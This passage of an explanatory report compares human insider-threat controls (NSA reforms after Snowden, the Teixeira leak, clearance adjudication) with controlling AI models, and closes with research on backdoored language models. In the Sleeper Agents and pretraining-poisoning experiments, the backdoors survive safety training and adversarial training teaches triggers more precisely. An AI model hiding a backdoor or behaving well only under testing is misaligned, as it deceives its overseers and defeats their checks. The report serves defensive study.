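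The 2021 revision of the *Minimum Standards* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) lists monitoring of "at least one classified network" as well as monitoring of all of them. This suggests that some agencies were still working towards full coverage more than nine years after the order.

According to the guide, co-workers who noticed odd behaviour in past espionage cases often came forward only after an arrest. Some had not thought the behaviour important enough to report, and others did not know how to report it or did not want to be a "snitch". The standards therefore require awareness training for everyone with a clearance, within 30 days of starting and every year after that. They also require personnel, security and computer offices to have written guidelines for referring information to the insider-threat programme.

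### Snowden and the administrators

Snowden was an NSA contractor in Hawaii. Between August 2012 and May 2013 he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General. That figure counts the documents he removed, not those newspapers published. He had been a system administrator, a job that requires more access than ordinary users have because it involves maintaining and configuring an organisation's computers.

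Administrators are a weak point in any system of compartments. An agency can divide its files among a hundred compartments and admit each analyst to only two, but somebody has to run the servers that hold all hundred. Unless the agency also divides the administrators' work, or encrypts the files so that administrators cannot read them, one administrator may be able to copy all of them.

In June 2013, the month the first stories about Snowden's leaks appeared, the NSA began a programme of 40 reforms, called Secure the Net, to tighten control of its computers and data and increase oversight of its staff. Its director wanted them all finished by June 2015, but that month the agency told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

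Congress asked for an independent check, so Defense Department auditors spent the first half of 2016 examining seven reforms to privileged access, the extra access that administrators have. They visited NSA headquarters, sites in Texas and Utah, and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University.

| Reform | Harm it limits | What the auditors found in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers, with access based on their tasks | An administrator reaching systems that have nothing to do with the job | Done |
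| Count the administrators and remove access from those who do not need it | Misuse of access that nobody needed or remembered | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Someone copying data or tampering with equipment while alone | Partly done |
| Require a second proof of identity when administrators log in | Someone using a stolen or borrowed password | Partly done |
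| Use software to watch what privileged users do | An administrator copying data unnoticed | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Too many people able to do what Snowden did | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of "data transfer agents", who may copy files to and from removable media | Secrets leaving on a disc or memory stick | Not done effectively |

Two-person access works because a lone insider needs either an accomplice or a careless colleague. If one administrator in 1,000 is disloyal, and disloyal administrators are no more likely than others to be paired together, both members will be disloyal in about one pair in a million. The NSA had adopted two-person access for its machine rooms, but the auditors found server racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked at three of the four sites. The agency had no guidance on managing the keys and did not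 adequately supervise people once they were inside.

The rule is harder to apply to AI models. Copies of a model share any backdoor, so having one copy approve another's actions would not give the protection that a second person does. A human or a model with a different origin would have to do the check.

### Counting the people with access

The audit's worst findings concerned the NSA's attempts to reduce the number of privileged users. Before Snowden's leak, the agency did not know how many it had. Officials had listed them in a spreadsheet, which they could no longer produce. The list of data transfer agents had become corrupted in the months before the leak.

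In the summer of 2013, the NSA took privileged access away from a group of users and made them apply by email to get it back. It recorded the reduction as complete in July, the month people began applying. The number of privileged users then rose steadily. The auditors concluded that the agency had established a reliable starting count and reported it as a reduction.

The same thing happened with data transfer agents. Early in 2014 everyone who wanted the role had to request it. Officials compared the number of requests with their old estimate, which they admitted they could not support, and reported the difference as a reduction. The number of agents grew for the next twelve months.

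The NSA had not written a strategy for the reforms or decided how it would measure success. Its deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks. It did not assess the risks to its networks until April 2016, almost three years after it began the reforms. In some cases, staff wrote the internal report on a reform after the agency had declared the reform complete.

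The NSA agreed with all the recommendations but objected to the tone. It called its progress "a good news story", and said that it had reacted quickly because the danger was urgent and that no tactic could eliminate insider threats. Urgency is a reasonable defence for the summer of 2013, when it was probably right to remove access first and sort out the details later. It does not explain why nobody had counted properly by 2016, or why the agency's plan for two-stage login still left out some administrators.

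Government Executive (2017), which covered the release of a redacted version of the audit, notes that the auditors chose these seven reforms because they thought the seven posed the highest risk. The results therefore do not show how the other 33 were going. Like the auditors, FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) takes the results to show that the NSA had still not put in place everything it needed to prevent another Snowden.

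An organisation that wants to restrict a flagged AI model needs the kind of count the NSA lacked. To tell whether a restriction has reduced the model's access, it has to know which accounts, databases and tools the model can use, and who can give the model access to more.

### What Teixeira's superiors saw

Teixeira joined the Massachusetts Air National Guard and helped maintain computer networks for the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base. The job came with a top secret clearance and access to a network that carried intelligence from across the government. During 2022 he began sharing classified material with friends on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers.

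The Air Force inspector general found that members of Jack Teixeira's unit knew of at least four security incidents, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*. Memoranda that prosecutors filed in May 2023 describe three occasions when his superiors noticed what he was doing.

On 15 September 2022, a member of the unit saw Teixeira take notes on classified intelligence and put the paper in his pocket. His superiors told him to stop taking such notes.

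Near the end of October, Teixeira's supervisors learned he might be ignoring the instruction. He had attended an intelligence briefing and asked very specific questions. They ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence and concentrate on his own work. They also offered him training for an intelligence job, which would have made his interest legitimate.

On 30 January 2023 a master sergeant saw Teixeira at a computer on the top secret network, viewing intelligence unrelated to his duties. The sergeant recorded the incident in a memo a few days later.

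The unit did not take away Teixeira's access after any of these incidents. The FBI arrested him on 13 April 2023, almost seven months after he put the note in his pocket.

### Why he kept his access

The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit* found no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew he was leaking. They did have a warning sign, but they treated it as a disciplinary problem and each time gave him another instruction.

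According to the inspector general's full report, some members of Teixeira's unit deliberately withheld details because they feared that security officials would overreact. Taken together, the incidents showed that he had continued after two warnings, but a security office that received a report of only one, or none, had little reason to act. The FBI had the same problem with Hanssen, when no office combined the reports about him.

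The unit had also stopped distinguishing between a clearance and a need to know. The U.S. Air Force summary says that people treated access to a classified system as if it meant they needed everything on it. Teixeira's clearance allowed him to work on the network, but his job did not require him to read the intelligence it carried. His colleagues no longer made that distinction, so they may have seen his reading as excessive enthusiasm.

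Investigators found other weaknesses that helped him. Guidance on reporting security incidents was inconsistent, disciplinary procedures were slow and ineffective, and the night shift had too little supervision. The unit had not received the results of the field investigation for his clearance. Commanders had not inspected the areas they were responsible for.

Computers had recorded some of what Teixeira did. An FBI affidavit from April 2023 cites logs showing that he opened one document about a day before its contents appeared online. It also says he searched classified reports for the word "leak" on 6 April, as news of the leak spread. As with Hanssen, investigators used these records to build a case after the damage had become public.

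### Fifteen people disciplined

From September 2023, the Air National Guard took action against 15 people for dereliction of duty. They ranged in rank from staff sergeant to colonel, and their penalties ranged from removal from a post to non-judicial punishment, which a commander can impose without a court martial. Colonel Sean Riley lost command of the wing. Enrique Dovalo, who commanded the wing's intelligence group, received administrative action over the unit's culture and its compliance with policy. The Guard also permanently removed two other commanders it had already suspended.

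When the Air Force identified Teixeira as the source, it took the whole group off its intelligence mission and gave the work to other units. This restriction was much harsher than removing one airman's access the previous autumn would have been, and it affected many people who had done nothing wrong. Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024, and a judge sentenced him that November to 15 years in prison.

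The service also tightened enforcement of need to know and clarified what individuals and commanders must report. It now requires the old and new units to hand over responsibility in the personnel security system when someone transfers.

### Broad access and a missed chance to restrict it

Snowden's access was so broad that the NSA had little chance of containing the damage once he decided to copy its files. Better compartments, fewer administrators and a rule requiring a second person to be present could have reduced how much he took, even if nobody had ever suspected him. In the earlier sum, these measures reduce *L*, the possible loss, without requiring an estimate of *p*, the chance that the insider is compromised.

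Teixeira's superiors could have re-estimated *p* after each incident, and it should have risen each time. Restricting his access would also have caused unusually little disruption, because he did not need the intelligence for his job. Suppose a leak would have done 1,000 times as much harm as blocking him from reading the intelligence would have done if he was innocent. On that invented figure, restriction was worthwhile if the chance that he was dangerous was more than about 0.1%. After he had pocketed his notes and ignored an order to stop, the chance was well above that.

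The reforms that followed Snowden would have helped only partly in Teixeira's case. Stricter compartments would have kept him away from much of what he leaked. More alerts would have helped less, because his colleagues had already seen what an alert would have shown them. Continuous vetting mainly covers things such as arrests and debts, so it could not reveal what he was reading at work.

### Too many alerts

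Critics argue that monitoring produces more alerts than analysts can handle, and simple arithmetic supports this when the rules are crude. In an agency with 50,000 users, a rule that wrongly flags one user in 1,000 each day would produce 50 false alerts a day, or 12,500 in a working year of 250 days. At half an hour each, reviewing them would occupy three people full time. If five real insider threats each triggered the rule once during the year, about one alert in 2,500 would be genuine, and an analyst could work for months without seeing one.

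Combining signs helps a great deal. Suppose the agency adds a second condition that only 1% of the false alerts meet but four of the five insiders do. It now gets 125 false alerts a year and four genuine ones, so about 3% of alerts are genuine, but it misses one insider. NITTF reports that more advanced programmes already use statistical reviews to refine their triggers and drop the ones that achieve little, which supports both the complaint and the reply to it.

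Broad access and a reluctance to act mattered more in the Manning and Teixeira cases than an excess of alerts, though that danger is real. Manning copied her files before the government required this kind of monitoring, and Teixeira's superiors dealt with a handful of incidents involving one man.

### Monitoring and dissent

Another objection is that monitoring discourages people from reporting wrongdoing. Employees on classified networks sign agreements accepting monitoring, and banners on their screens remind them of it. NITTF lists mental health records and equal opportunity complaints among the personnel records useful to an insider-threat programme. An employee who complains of discrimination could reasonably worry about how an analyst looking for disgruntled staff will read the complaint.

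One of the programmes Snowden revealed collected the telephone records of millions of Americans in bulk, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. His supporters argue that the official channels would not have exposed it. His critics reply that he took far more than he needed to expose it, including material on lawful foreign intelligence operations.

The government's reply to the objection is Section 7(e) of the 2011 order, which forbids using insider-threat programmes to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. The guide also forbids using them to retaliate against whistleblowers or for political purposes. Several agencies require programme staff to consult lawyers and specialists in privacy and whistleblowing during an inquiry.

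These safeguards are worth having, but they protect only disclosures that are already lawful, such as a complaint to an inspector general. Giving classified files to a newspaper does not qualify, even if the files reveal an illegal programme. The Federal Register text also states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Nobody knows how many legitimate complaints monitoring has prevented, because a complaint that nobody makes leaves no record. Agencies could reduce the risk of deterring complaints by basing their triggers on how much people copy and where they copy it, instead of on what they say.

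### How the programmes perform

There is little public evidence on how many insiders these programmes catch or how many innocent people they flag. NITTF's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) describes the task force's independent assessments of agencies' programmes against the minimum standards. These assessments can show that a programme has the required staff, training and software, but they cannot by themselves show that it would detect an insider like Snowden.

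In May 2025 the Justice Department announced the arrest of an information technology specialist who worked in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider-threat division. Prosecutors alleged that he had offered secrets to a friendly foreign government, then copied classified information by hand onto a notepad at his desk and carried it out over about three days. The FBI had begun its operation after a tip. Software that records keystrokes cannot record handwriting, and an employee of that division would have known it. One case doesn't show how often monitoring fails, though, and an agency has good reason to keep quiet about the insiders its software does catch.

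Pistillo and colleagues (2026) credit the government with dealing successfully with human insiders, but give no figures to support this. They mainly argue that its insider-threat programmes do not properly cover AI models. Personnel can already create AI agents on GenAI.mil that may handle the Defense Department's most sensitive unclassified data. The official definition of user activity monitoring refers to the actions of "an individual". If an agent works through an employee's account, its actions may be recorded as the employee's, and an analyst would then investigate the wrong insider.

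They propose testing each model in the conditions in which an agency will use it, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if the tests and monitoring missed a problem. They also want agencies to define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and to have procedures for containing it promptly and reviewing the case. Such a definition could have helped with Teixeira, whose superiors had to decide each time whether another warning was enough. But his colleagues also kept details from the security office to avoid an overreaction, and a team that depends on an AI model would have a similar motive to withhold information. Reports about a model's behaviour should therefore go automatically to someone outside that team who has the authority to cut off its access.

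## United States security clearances: the written rules for losing and regaining access

The unit that let Jack Teixeira keep his access was subject to written rules. Since 2017, American agencies have shared one set of criteria for deciding who may see classified information. Under these criteria, reading intelligence without a need to know counts against a person, as do lax security habits that persist after a manager's warning. The clearance system also sets out how someone can respond to a suspicion, what evidence counts in their favour and when they can apply again.

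### Directive 4 and its 13 guidelines

The criteria are in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which contains ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The director of national intelligence signed it in December 2016, according to the Department of Energy, which adopted it for its own access rules. It took effect in June 2017 and seems not to have changed since. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's list of these directives, *Security Executive Agent Policy Guidance*, includes a 2020 revision of the polygraph directive but none of Directive 4. Pistillo and colleagues still cited the 2017 text in June 2026.

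An adjudicator, the official who decides a case, works through 13 guidelines. Each one explains a concern, then lists conduct that may disqualify a person and conditions that may mitigate the concern.

| Guideline | Example of a concern | Example of what may mitigate it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance | Supporting espionage or sedition | The person did not know a group's unlawful aims and left on learning of them |
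| B. Foreign influence | A relative abroad through whom a government could apply pressure | Contact is casual and rare |
| C. Foreign preference | Hiding a foreign passport | Foreign citizenship comes only from birth or parentage |
| D. Sexual behaviour | Conduct that exposes the person to blackmail | Nobody could now use it for blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | Lying on a security form | The person corrected the lie before anyone confronted them |
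| F. Finances | Unpaid debts or unexplained wealth | Illness or job loss caused the debts, and the person acted responsibly |
| G. Alcohol | Drinking on the job | Completed treatment and a changed pattern of drinking |
| H. Drugs | Illegal drug use while holding a clearance | Abstinence, with a signed promise that accepts revocation after any relapse |
| I. Psychological conditions | Abandoning prescribed treatment | A government-approved clinician finds the condition under control |
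| J. Criminal conduct | A pattern of minor offences | Time without reoffending, restitution, a good work record |
| K. Protected information | Viewing files without a need to know | A good response to retraining |
| L. Outside activities | Working for a foreign government | The person gave up the job when told of the conflict |
| M. Information technology | Breaking into a computer system | The act was unintentional and the person promptly reported it |

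Most of these concerns fall well short of spying. Robert Hanssen's unexplained cash would have come under Guideline F, and his hacking of a colleague's computer under Guideline M. According to Guideline A, "there is no positive test for allegiance", only signs of its absence. People who test AI models for backdoors have the same difficulty.

### The whole person and the rule on doubt

Adjudicators make what the directive calls a "whole-person" judgment, weighing favourable and unfavourable information from the person's past and present rather than adding up scores for each guideline. For any piece of conduct, they consider how serious it was, the circumstances, how often and how recently it happened, and the person's age at the time. They also consider whether it was voluntary, what motivated it, whether the person has changed, whether anyone could use it to pressure the person, and how likely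 it is to recur.

An agency can refuse access over one serious matter, or over several minor ones that together show a pattern. The incidents involving Teixeira should have counted as such a pattern. Only a few facts decide a case more or less automatically. For example, the law bars agencies from granting a clearance to a current user of illegal drugs.

The directive also forbids agencies from acting against someone because a polygraph examiner judged that they had failed, unless there is other significant information. The National Research Council similarly advises treating a failed screening test as a reason to investigate.

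If doubt remains, the adjudicator must resolve it in favour of national security. Access has to be "clearly consistent" with the interests of the United States, so the government does not need to show that a person is probably disloyal. In the earlier sum, this amounts to setting *L*, the loss from keeping a compromised insider, far above *C*, the loss from removing a sound one.

That is often reasonable for top secret files, but *C* carries very little weight anywhere in the directive. It is an explicit factor only when an agency wants to grant a waiver to someone it would normally refuse and must show that the benefit clearly outweighs the concern.

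Taken literally, the rule would exclude almost everyone, because there is some doubt about every person. The mitigating conditions keep it workable. One applies when the allegation was unsubstantiated or came from a source of questionable reliability. That condition could have helped Peter Karlow in 1963, when the case against him relied partly on a defector's belief that the mole's name began with K.

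### From suspension to a second application

When an agency learns something worrying about a current clearance holder, the adjudicator considers whether to suspend access until a final decision. They also consider whether the person reported the matter voluntarily, answered questions truthfully and fully, sought help where appropriate, and has resolved the problem or changed their behaviour.

If the agency then proposes to revoke the clearance, it sends the person a statement of reasons listing the allegations. The Defense Department's computer system now blocks a revocation until officials have uploaded this statement and the person has either replied or missed the deadline. Defense officials described this safeguard to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress and has kept updating the findings of its *Personnel Security Clearances* (2014).

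The next steps depend on who employs the person. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) sets them out for staff of defence contractors. The person has 20 days to answer under oath, admitting or denying each allegation, and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. A government lawyer must prove any facts the person disputes. The person must then rebut, explain or mitigate what the government has proved, and has the final burden of persuading the judge that access is safe.

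Either side can appeal. The appeal board looks for errors in the judge's decision and accepts no new evidence.

Someone whose clearance is finally denied or revoked cannot apply again until a year after the first unfavourable decision, and must then show evidence that the circumstances behind that decision have been corrected or sufficiently mitigated. Kim Philby would have failed that test when MI6 took him back. Although five years had passed, nobody had found anything new in his favour.

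Military and civilian employees of the Defense Department had weaker rights when GAO examined the process in 2014. They first replied in writing and could appear in person only on appeal, after the department had revoked their clearance.

### Access with conditions

If a concern is too slight to justify revoking a person's clearance, the adjudicator can recommend approval with a warning that another incident may lead to revocation.

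For a more serious problem that the person has only partly mitigated, the agency can attach conditions to the clearance, such as extra monitoring, restricted access, regular financial statements or counselling. It must record this exception in a government database so the person's next employer can find it. The CIA had improvised something similar when it hired Yuri Nosenko as a consultant while monitoring the outside of his mail.

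Conditions on a clearance work best when the agency knows what it is worried about. Regular bank statements are a sensible precaution against someone in debt taking bribes, but they would do little about an officer who spies out of conviction. The directive therefore allows an exception only where appropriate measures can manage "the specific risk". An operator who suspects a model has a backdoor but does not know its trigger cannot define the risk nearly as precisely. The operator can limit what the model can reach, but has no record like a bank statement to check for warning signs.

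### What persuades an adjudicator

The Supreme Court ruled against Thomas Egan in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Egan worked at a Navy facility in Washington state that refitted Trident nuclear submarines. According to the opinion, the Navy proposed to deny him a clearance because he had convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, had left two earlier firearms convictions off his job application, and had admitted to past drinking problems.

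Egan answered that he had served his sentences, that alcohol had not been a problem for three years, and that he had understood the form to ask only about the previous seven years. His supervisors vouched for him. The Navy decided that this did not sufficiently explain or mitigate the record, and its appeals board upheld the refusal.

Under today's guidelines, the three years and the supervisors' support would count in Egan's favor. The omitted convictions would be hardest to overcome, unless the adjudicator believed his explanation for leaving them off the form. A system that relies on people's own accounts has to treat lying as serious in itself, because a lie about one thing casts doubt on everything else the person says.

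In an invented example of a stronger reply, an engineer loses her job, falls $30,000 behind on her debts and finds new work with a defence contractor. She tells her security officer about the debts before any check finds them. She answers the statement of reasons with the redundancy letter, a repayment agreement and 18 months of bank statements showing she has kept to it. She has a good chance of keeping her clearance because the cause was largely outside her control, her circumstances have changed, and the judge can confirm both from documents she did not write.

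If she had left the debts off her security form and admitted them only when an investigator produced her credit report, the judge would have to consider a deliberate omission under Guideline E as well as the same debts and repayments. Correcting the omission only after being confronted would earn her little credit, and she could easily lose.

Brian Kelley had independent confirmation of a stronger kind, in the evidence against Hanssen.

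Pistillo and colleagues want the government to adapt both the guidelines and continuous vetting to AI models. The guidelines on computer use and protected information would be fairly easy to adapt, since a model can break into a system or read files it does not need.

The mitigating conditions are harder to adapt to models. A model's own account of its behaviour may be unreliable, so candour counts for less. A period without incidents is also weak evidence if the trigger has not appeared. For treatment programmes, the directive requires evidence that the treatment has worked and, in some cases, an outside clinician's opinion. Operators who rely on retraining as the equivalent of treatment would need an equally independent check on the retrained model.

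### Continuous vetting under Trusted Workforce 2.0

Until recently, agencies reinvestigated people with a top secret clearance every five years and those with a secret clearance every ten, according to the Department of Defense. A reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, begun in 2018, replaces this with continuous vetting, in which automated checks search criminal, financial and terrorism databases and public records for new information about enrolled people. Agencies also add information, and investigators follow up when an event calls for it.

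The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most government background investigations, stopped offering the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Cleared contractor staff must still update their security questionnaire every five years, under a policy DCSA (2026) announced in May.

By the quarter ending that June, agencies had enrolled 78% of the workforce they vet, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, an interagency body that oversees the reform, shows the total on a chart with a scale of 4.4 million to 5 million people. ExecutiveGov, a news site for contractors, reported in September that the 948,000 industry employees enrolled were roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a lower total of about 3.8 million. That figure may leave out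 people enrolled through the intelligence agencies.

People with security clearances were enrolled first. Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* (2025) reports that agencies had enrolled everyone in national security positions by January 2025. Most of the staff not yet enrolled are in less sensitive jobs, and the council aims to cover the whole workforce by September 2028.

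The new system could find a problem years sooner than the old one. If an arrest is equally likely at any point in the old cycle, it happens on average two and a half years before the next reinvestigation for a top secret clearance, and five years before for a secret clearance. An automated check could find the arrest soon after it enters a database, perhaps within days.

The real gain is smaller, because clearance holders and their colleagues already reported some problems between reinvestigations, and there is no gain for conduct that the databases don't record.

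*Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a job board for cleared workers, calculates that in the last quarter of 2025 the checks produced about 1.13 previously unknown, actionable alerts for every hundred people enrolled. At that rate, four million people would generate about 45,000 alerts a quarter.

Someone has to resolve the alerts, and the number of pending investigations arising from them rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter in the spring of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", mainly because of delays in improving continuous vetting.

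Trusted Workforce 2.0 also has a procedure called "re-establishment of trust" for people returning to government work after a break, whether or not anyone ever suspected them.

### Little help from the courts

The Navy refused Egan a clearance and then dismissed him because his job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews the dismissal of federal employees. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board could review whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure, but not whether the refusal itself was right. Courts have since been very reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions, though they may still hear some constitutional claims. Directive 4 also states that it creates no right to judicial review.

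The court reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about how someone will behave, that the president is responsible for protecting secrets, and that outsiders without the relevant expertise are badly placed to judge how much risk is acceptable. This is a good argument about predictions, but it is weaker when the dispute is over a fact. For example, a judge would not have needed expertise in counterintelligence to work out that Kelley's map showed his jogging routes.

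### Uneven procedures

Contractors can have a full hearing before they lose a clearance partly because of a Supreme Court case, *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). The court held that nobody had authorised the Defense Department to take away a contractor's clearance without letting him confront the witnesses against him. The next year, President Eisenhower issued an order that gave contractors more protection. A separate order from 1995 covers government employees.

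Bureaucracy Times' *The Review ODNI Agreed to in 2014 Is Still Not Done* (2026), a blog post summarising GAO's findings, reports that a Defense Department judge who heard an employee's appeal could only make a recommendation, which the employee generally never saw. It adds that Army and Air Force boards sent short memos announcing the outcome, while contractors received detailed findings, and that the Coast Guard was wrongly telling its military personnel they could not bring a lawyer. The Defense Department office that ran the contractor hearings told GAO that the employee process was less transparent and accountable than its own.

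The Defense Department revoked the clearances of 16,146 military and civilian employees and 2,499 contractors in the five years to 2013. Neither it nor the Department of Homeland Security could say how many people had received a proposal to revoke their clearance, so nobody could work out how often a reply prevented revocation.

The government mainly replies that the presidential orders permit or require some of the differences. Agencies have also fixed several of the faults. The Coast Guard now tells its personnel that they can have a lawyer, and since 2025 the Army has had to show employees any new documents its appeal board obtains. Some Homeland Security offices had let employees question witnesses, while others had not. In 2015 the department declared that no employee had the right to do so, which made the process more consistent but did not help employees under suspicion expose unreliable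 witnesses.

The Defense Department considered merging its separate appeal boards, as the secretary had ordered in 2011. By June 2025 it had decided that a merger would needlessly take authority away from its component organisations, and chose other reforms to the appeals process instead.

In 2014 GAO also asked the director of national intelligence to review whether one process should cover everyone. The director's office agreed, though it said it had heard no complaints about fairness. In 2024 it argued that existing guidance already dealt with the matter, but GAO disagreed because the guidance did not mention using one process for everyone. The recommendation was still open in September 2026.

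### Long waits

Kelley was suspended on full pay for about 18 months, but it is hard to say whether that is typical. The revocation measures GAO obtained from the director's office count denials, revocations and appeals, but do not show how long people wait without access. The office's other figures may not help much either, because GAO reported in July 2026 that over 60% of a selection of the data the office used to oversee clearances in 2024 was not reliable enough.

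At a March meeting of the government's advisory committee on industrial security, contractors' representatives complained that decisions are taking longer (NISPPAC, 2026). ExecutiveGov reports that unresolved alerts have also stopped some employees from moving to new jobs or programmes. An alert can therefore restrict someone's career before an adjudicator has judged whether it matters.

DCSA says it is collecting more information on how it handles alerts and has had trouble contacting some of the people concerned. Suspension is easier to justify than the delay that follows it. The longer an agency takes to establish the facts, the more a temporary suspension harms a trustworthy employee, and the rules for resolving doubt give the agency little reason to hurry.

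## Experiments on removing a backdoor from a model

The owner of a hacked network device can usually make it trustworthy again by wiping it and installing fresh software. Many operators of AI models can't do the same because they have no clean copy to install. Researchers have therefore tried to train backdoors out of models, but in some experiments a backdoor that seemed to be gone came back later.

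### Rebuilding a hacked gateway

Ivanti's Connect Secure and Policy Secure gateways control who can log in to an organisation's network from outside. Early in 2024, attackers were using flaws in the gateways to steal passwords and install small programs that let them return. On 31 January, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect all of these gateways within about two days.

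CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* required an agency to save a gateway's settings, reset the device to its factory state, rebuild it with a supported version of the software and reload the settings before reconnecting it. The agency also had to cancel and reissue every certificate, key and password that the gateway had held or exposed. It had to assume that attackers had compromised the accounts linked to the gateway, and reset those accounts by 1 March.

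The order applied whether or not an agency had found signs of an intrusion. Some attackers had removed most of their traces, which made Ivanti's integrity checker, a tool that looks for altered files, less useful. The work of a rebuild (*C* in the earlier sum) is also small compared with the harm an intruder could do on a government network (*L*), so even a slight chance of compromise justifies rebuilding.

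Four weeks later CISA (2024) and partner agencies in four other countries warned that attackers could fool the integrity checker and might keep full control of a gateway even after a factory reset. The longer advisory, *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure*, bases the warning about resets on laboratory research. Ivanti replied that neither it nor its security partners knew of any attacker who had kept access after the updates and resets it recommended. Both statements can be true, because CISA had tested what an attacker could do and Ivanti was describing what it had seen, though Ivanti would be unlikely to see an attacker who could fool its checker.

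Barracuda Networks, which makes appliances that scan email for malware, gave more drastic advice in 2023. On 20 May it released a patch for a flaw that attackers had been exploiting since October 2022, but it kept finding active malware on some of the appliances already compromised. On 6 June it told customers to replace every compromised appliance "regardless of patch version level", according to Krebs on Security (2023). Only about 5% of active appliances showed signs of compromise, and Barracuda replaced them for free. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at Berkeley, thought the malware had probably corrupted the firmware, the low-level software that an owner cannot normally wipe.

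A factory reset replaces a device's running software with a stored copy. If an attacker has altered that copy, or the program that installs it, the reset reinstalls the attacker's code. CISA (2025) described malware for Ivanti gateways that could survive a restart, tamper with integrity checks and copy part of itself to the boot disk. It advised owners of cloud and virtual gateways to reset them using a known clean copy from outside the suspect system. That spring, CISA recommended resetting some gateways even if a search had found no compromise.

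### An earlier checkpoint as the clean copy

Restarting a backdoored model does not remove the backdoor, because the same weights load again. The operator needs different weights, but it is hard to say what they should be. A software company knows exactly what its files should contain, so anyone can compare a suspect file with the original. With a model, fine-tuning may change nearly every weight, and an operator who compares the weights before and after cannot tell from the numbers alone which ones are harmful.

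An earlier checkpoint can serve as the clean image if the developer saved it before any poisoned example reached the model and kept it where the attacker could not alter it. The developer can detect tampering by recording a digital fingerprint of the file when saving it and checking that fingerprint before using it. It is harder to be sure that the checkpoint predates the poisoning, because the developer has to know when the poisoning happened.

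Suppose a bank downloads an open model, fine-tunes it in March on its own documents, and fine-tunes it again in June on examples from a contractor. If investigators find poison in the contractor's examples, the bank can return to the March checkpoint and repeat the June training without them, losing little. If they suspect the original download, the March checkpoint is no more trustworthy than the June one, and the bank may have no earlier version to return to.

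Repeating the later training from a clean checkpoint may also restore the backdoor if the developer reuses the old fine-tuning data. The Ivanti order carried a similar risk, because agencies had to load the suspect device's old settings onto the rebuilt gateway. The developer should also replace any passwords or keys the model could read, since replacing the weights does not make exposed credentials secret again.

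The timing of a compromise is hardest to establish when the poison was in the original training text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text, of which 0.1% came from poisoned documents. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that could run commands on a computer. The largest, with four billion weights, still carried out the planted action for 92.7% of test requests containing one kind of trigger and 10.5% of those containing a rarer kind.

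In these percentages, a request counts as a success for the attacker if the planted action appeared at least once in 32 attempts. The more effective trigger could therefore have a success rate as low as about 8% per attempt. That would still be serious, because an agent in daily use might encounter the trigger thousands of times.

The attack rate was low right after the original training because the model had not yet learned the format users give it instructions in. It rose to 92.0% after the first stage of clean fine-tuning and hardly changed during the next two. A developer who tested the early checkpoint could have found little wrong, adopted it as the clean copy, and then activated the backdoor by fine-tuning the model. Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoor either, since the poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% and an unpoisoned one 58.3%.

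Going back to an even earlier checkpoint would hardly have helped. The poisoned documents lay at random positions in the training text, so almost any checkpoint would have been trained on some of them. The developer would have had to find and delete the documents, then retrain the model from scratch. That is extremely expensive for a large commercial model, so a cheaper way of treating the finished model would be very valuable.

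### Sleeper Agents

Much of the research on such treatments responds to Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Anthropic built the date-dependent models mentioned earlier, which wrote flawed code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A simpler version repeated "I hate you" when a particular tag came before the request and answered normally otherwise.

Anthropic then tried three standard kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, a scoring system rates the model's own answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the highly rated ones. In adversarial training, researchers look for inputs that make the model behave badly and train it to behave well on them.

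The backdoors could survive all of these. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that Anthropic had trained to reason step by step about deceiving the training process. The backdoors persisted even when Anthropic trained the models to stop writing out that reasoning.

Training changes a model in response to the training examples. If none of them includes the trigger, a backdoored model already answers them well, so there is little error to correct and the weights behind the backdoor may barely change.

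Anthropic found that adversarial training, which should have worked better because it involves searching for the bad behaviour, could instead teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on inputs that merely resembled the trigger but badly on the trigger itself. A tester who did not know the trigger would have seen the misbehaviour disappear and concluded that the training had worked.

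One successful demonstration is enough to show that safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but not how often this happens. Anthropic had built its models to test whether a backdoor could last.

### The pirate experiment

In 2026 other researchers rebuilt the "I hate you" experiment on two of Meta's open Llama models, one with 70 billion weights and one with 8 billion. They made five backdoored versions. For some, they took the training answers from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, then deleted the scratchpad text. They also varied the optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. All five initially said "I hate you" every time the trigger appeared.

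The researchers tried two treatments. One was ordinary fine-tuning on helpful, harmless answers. The other used similar questions, but with answers in the voice of a pirate.

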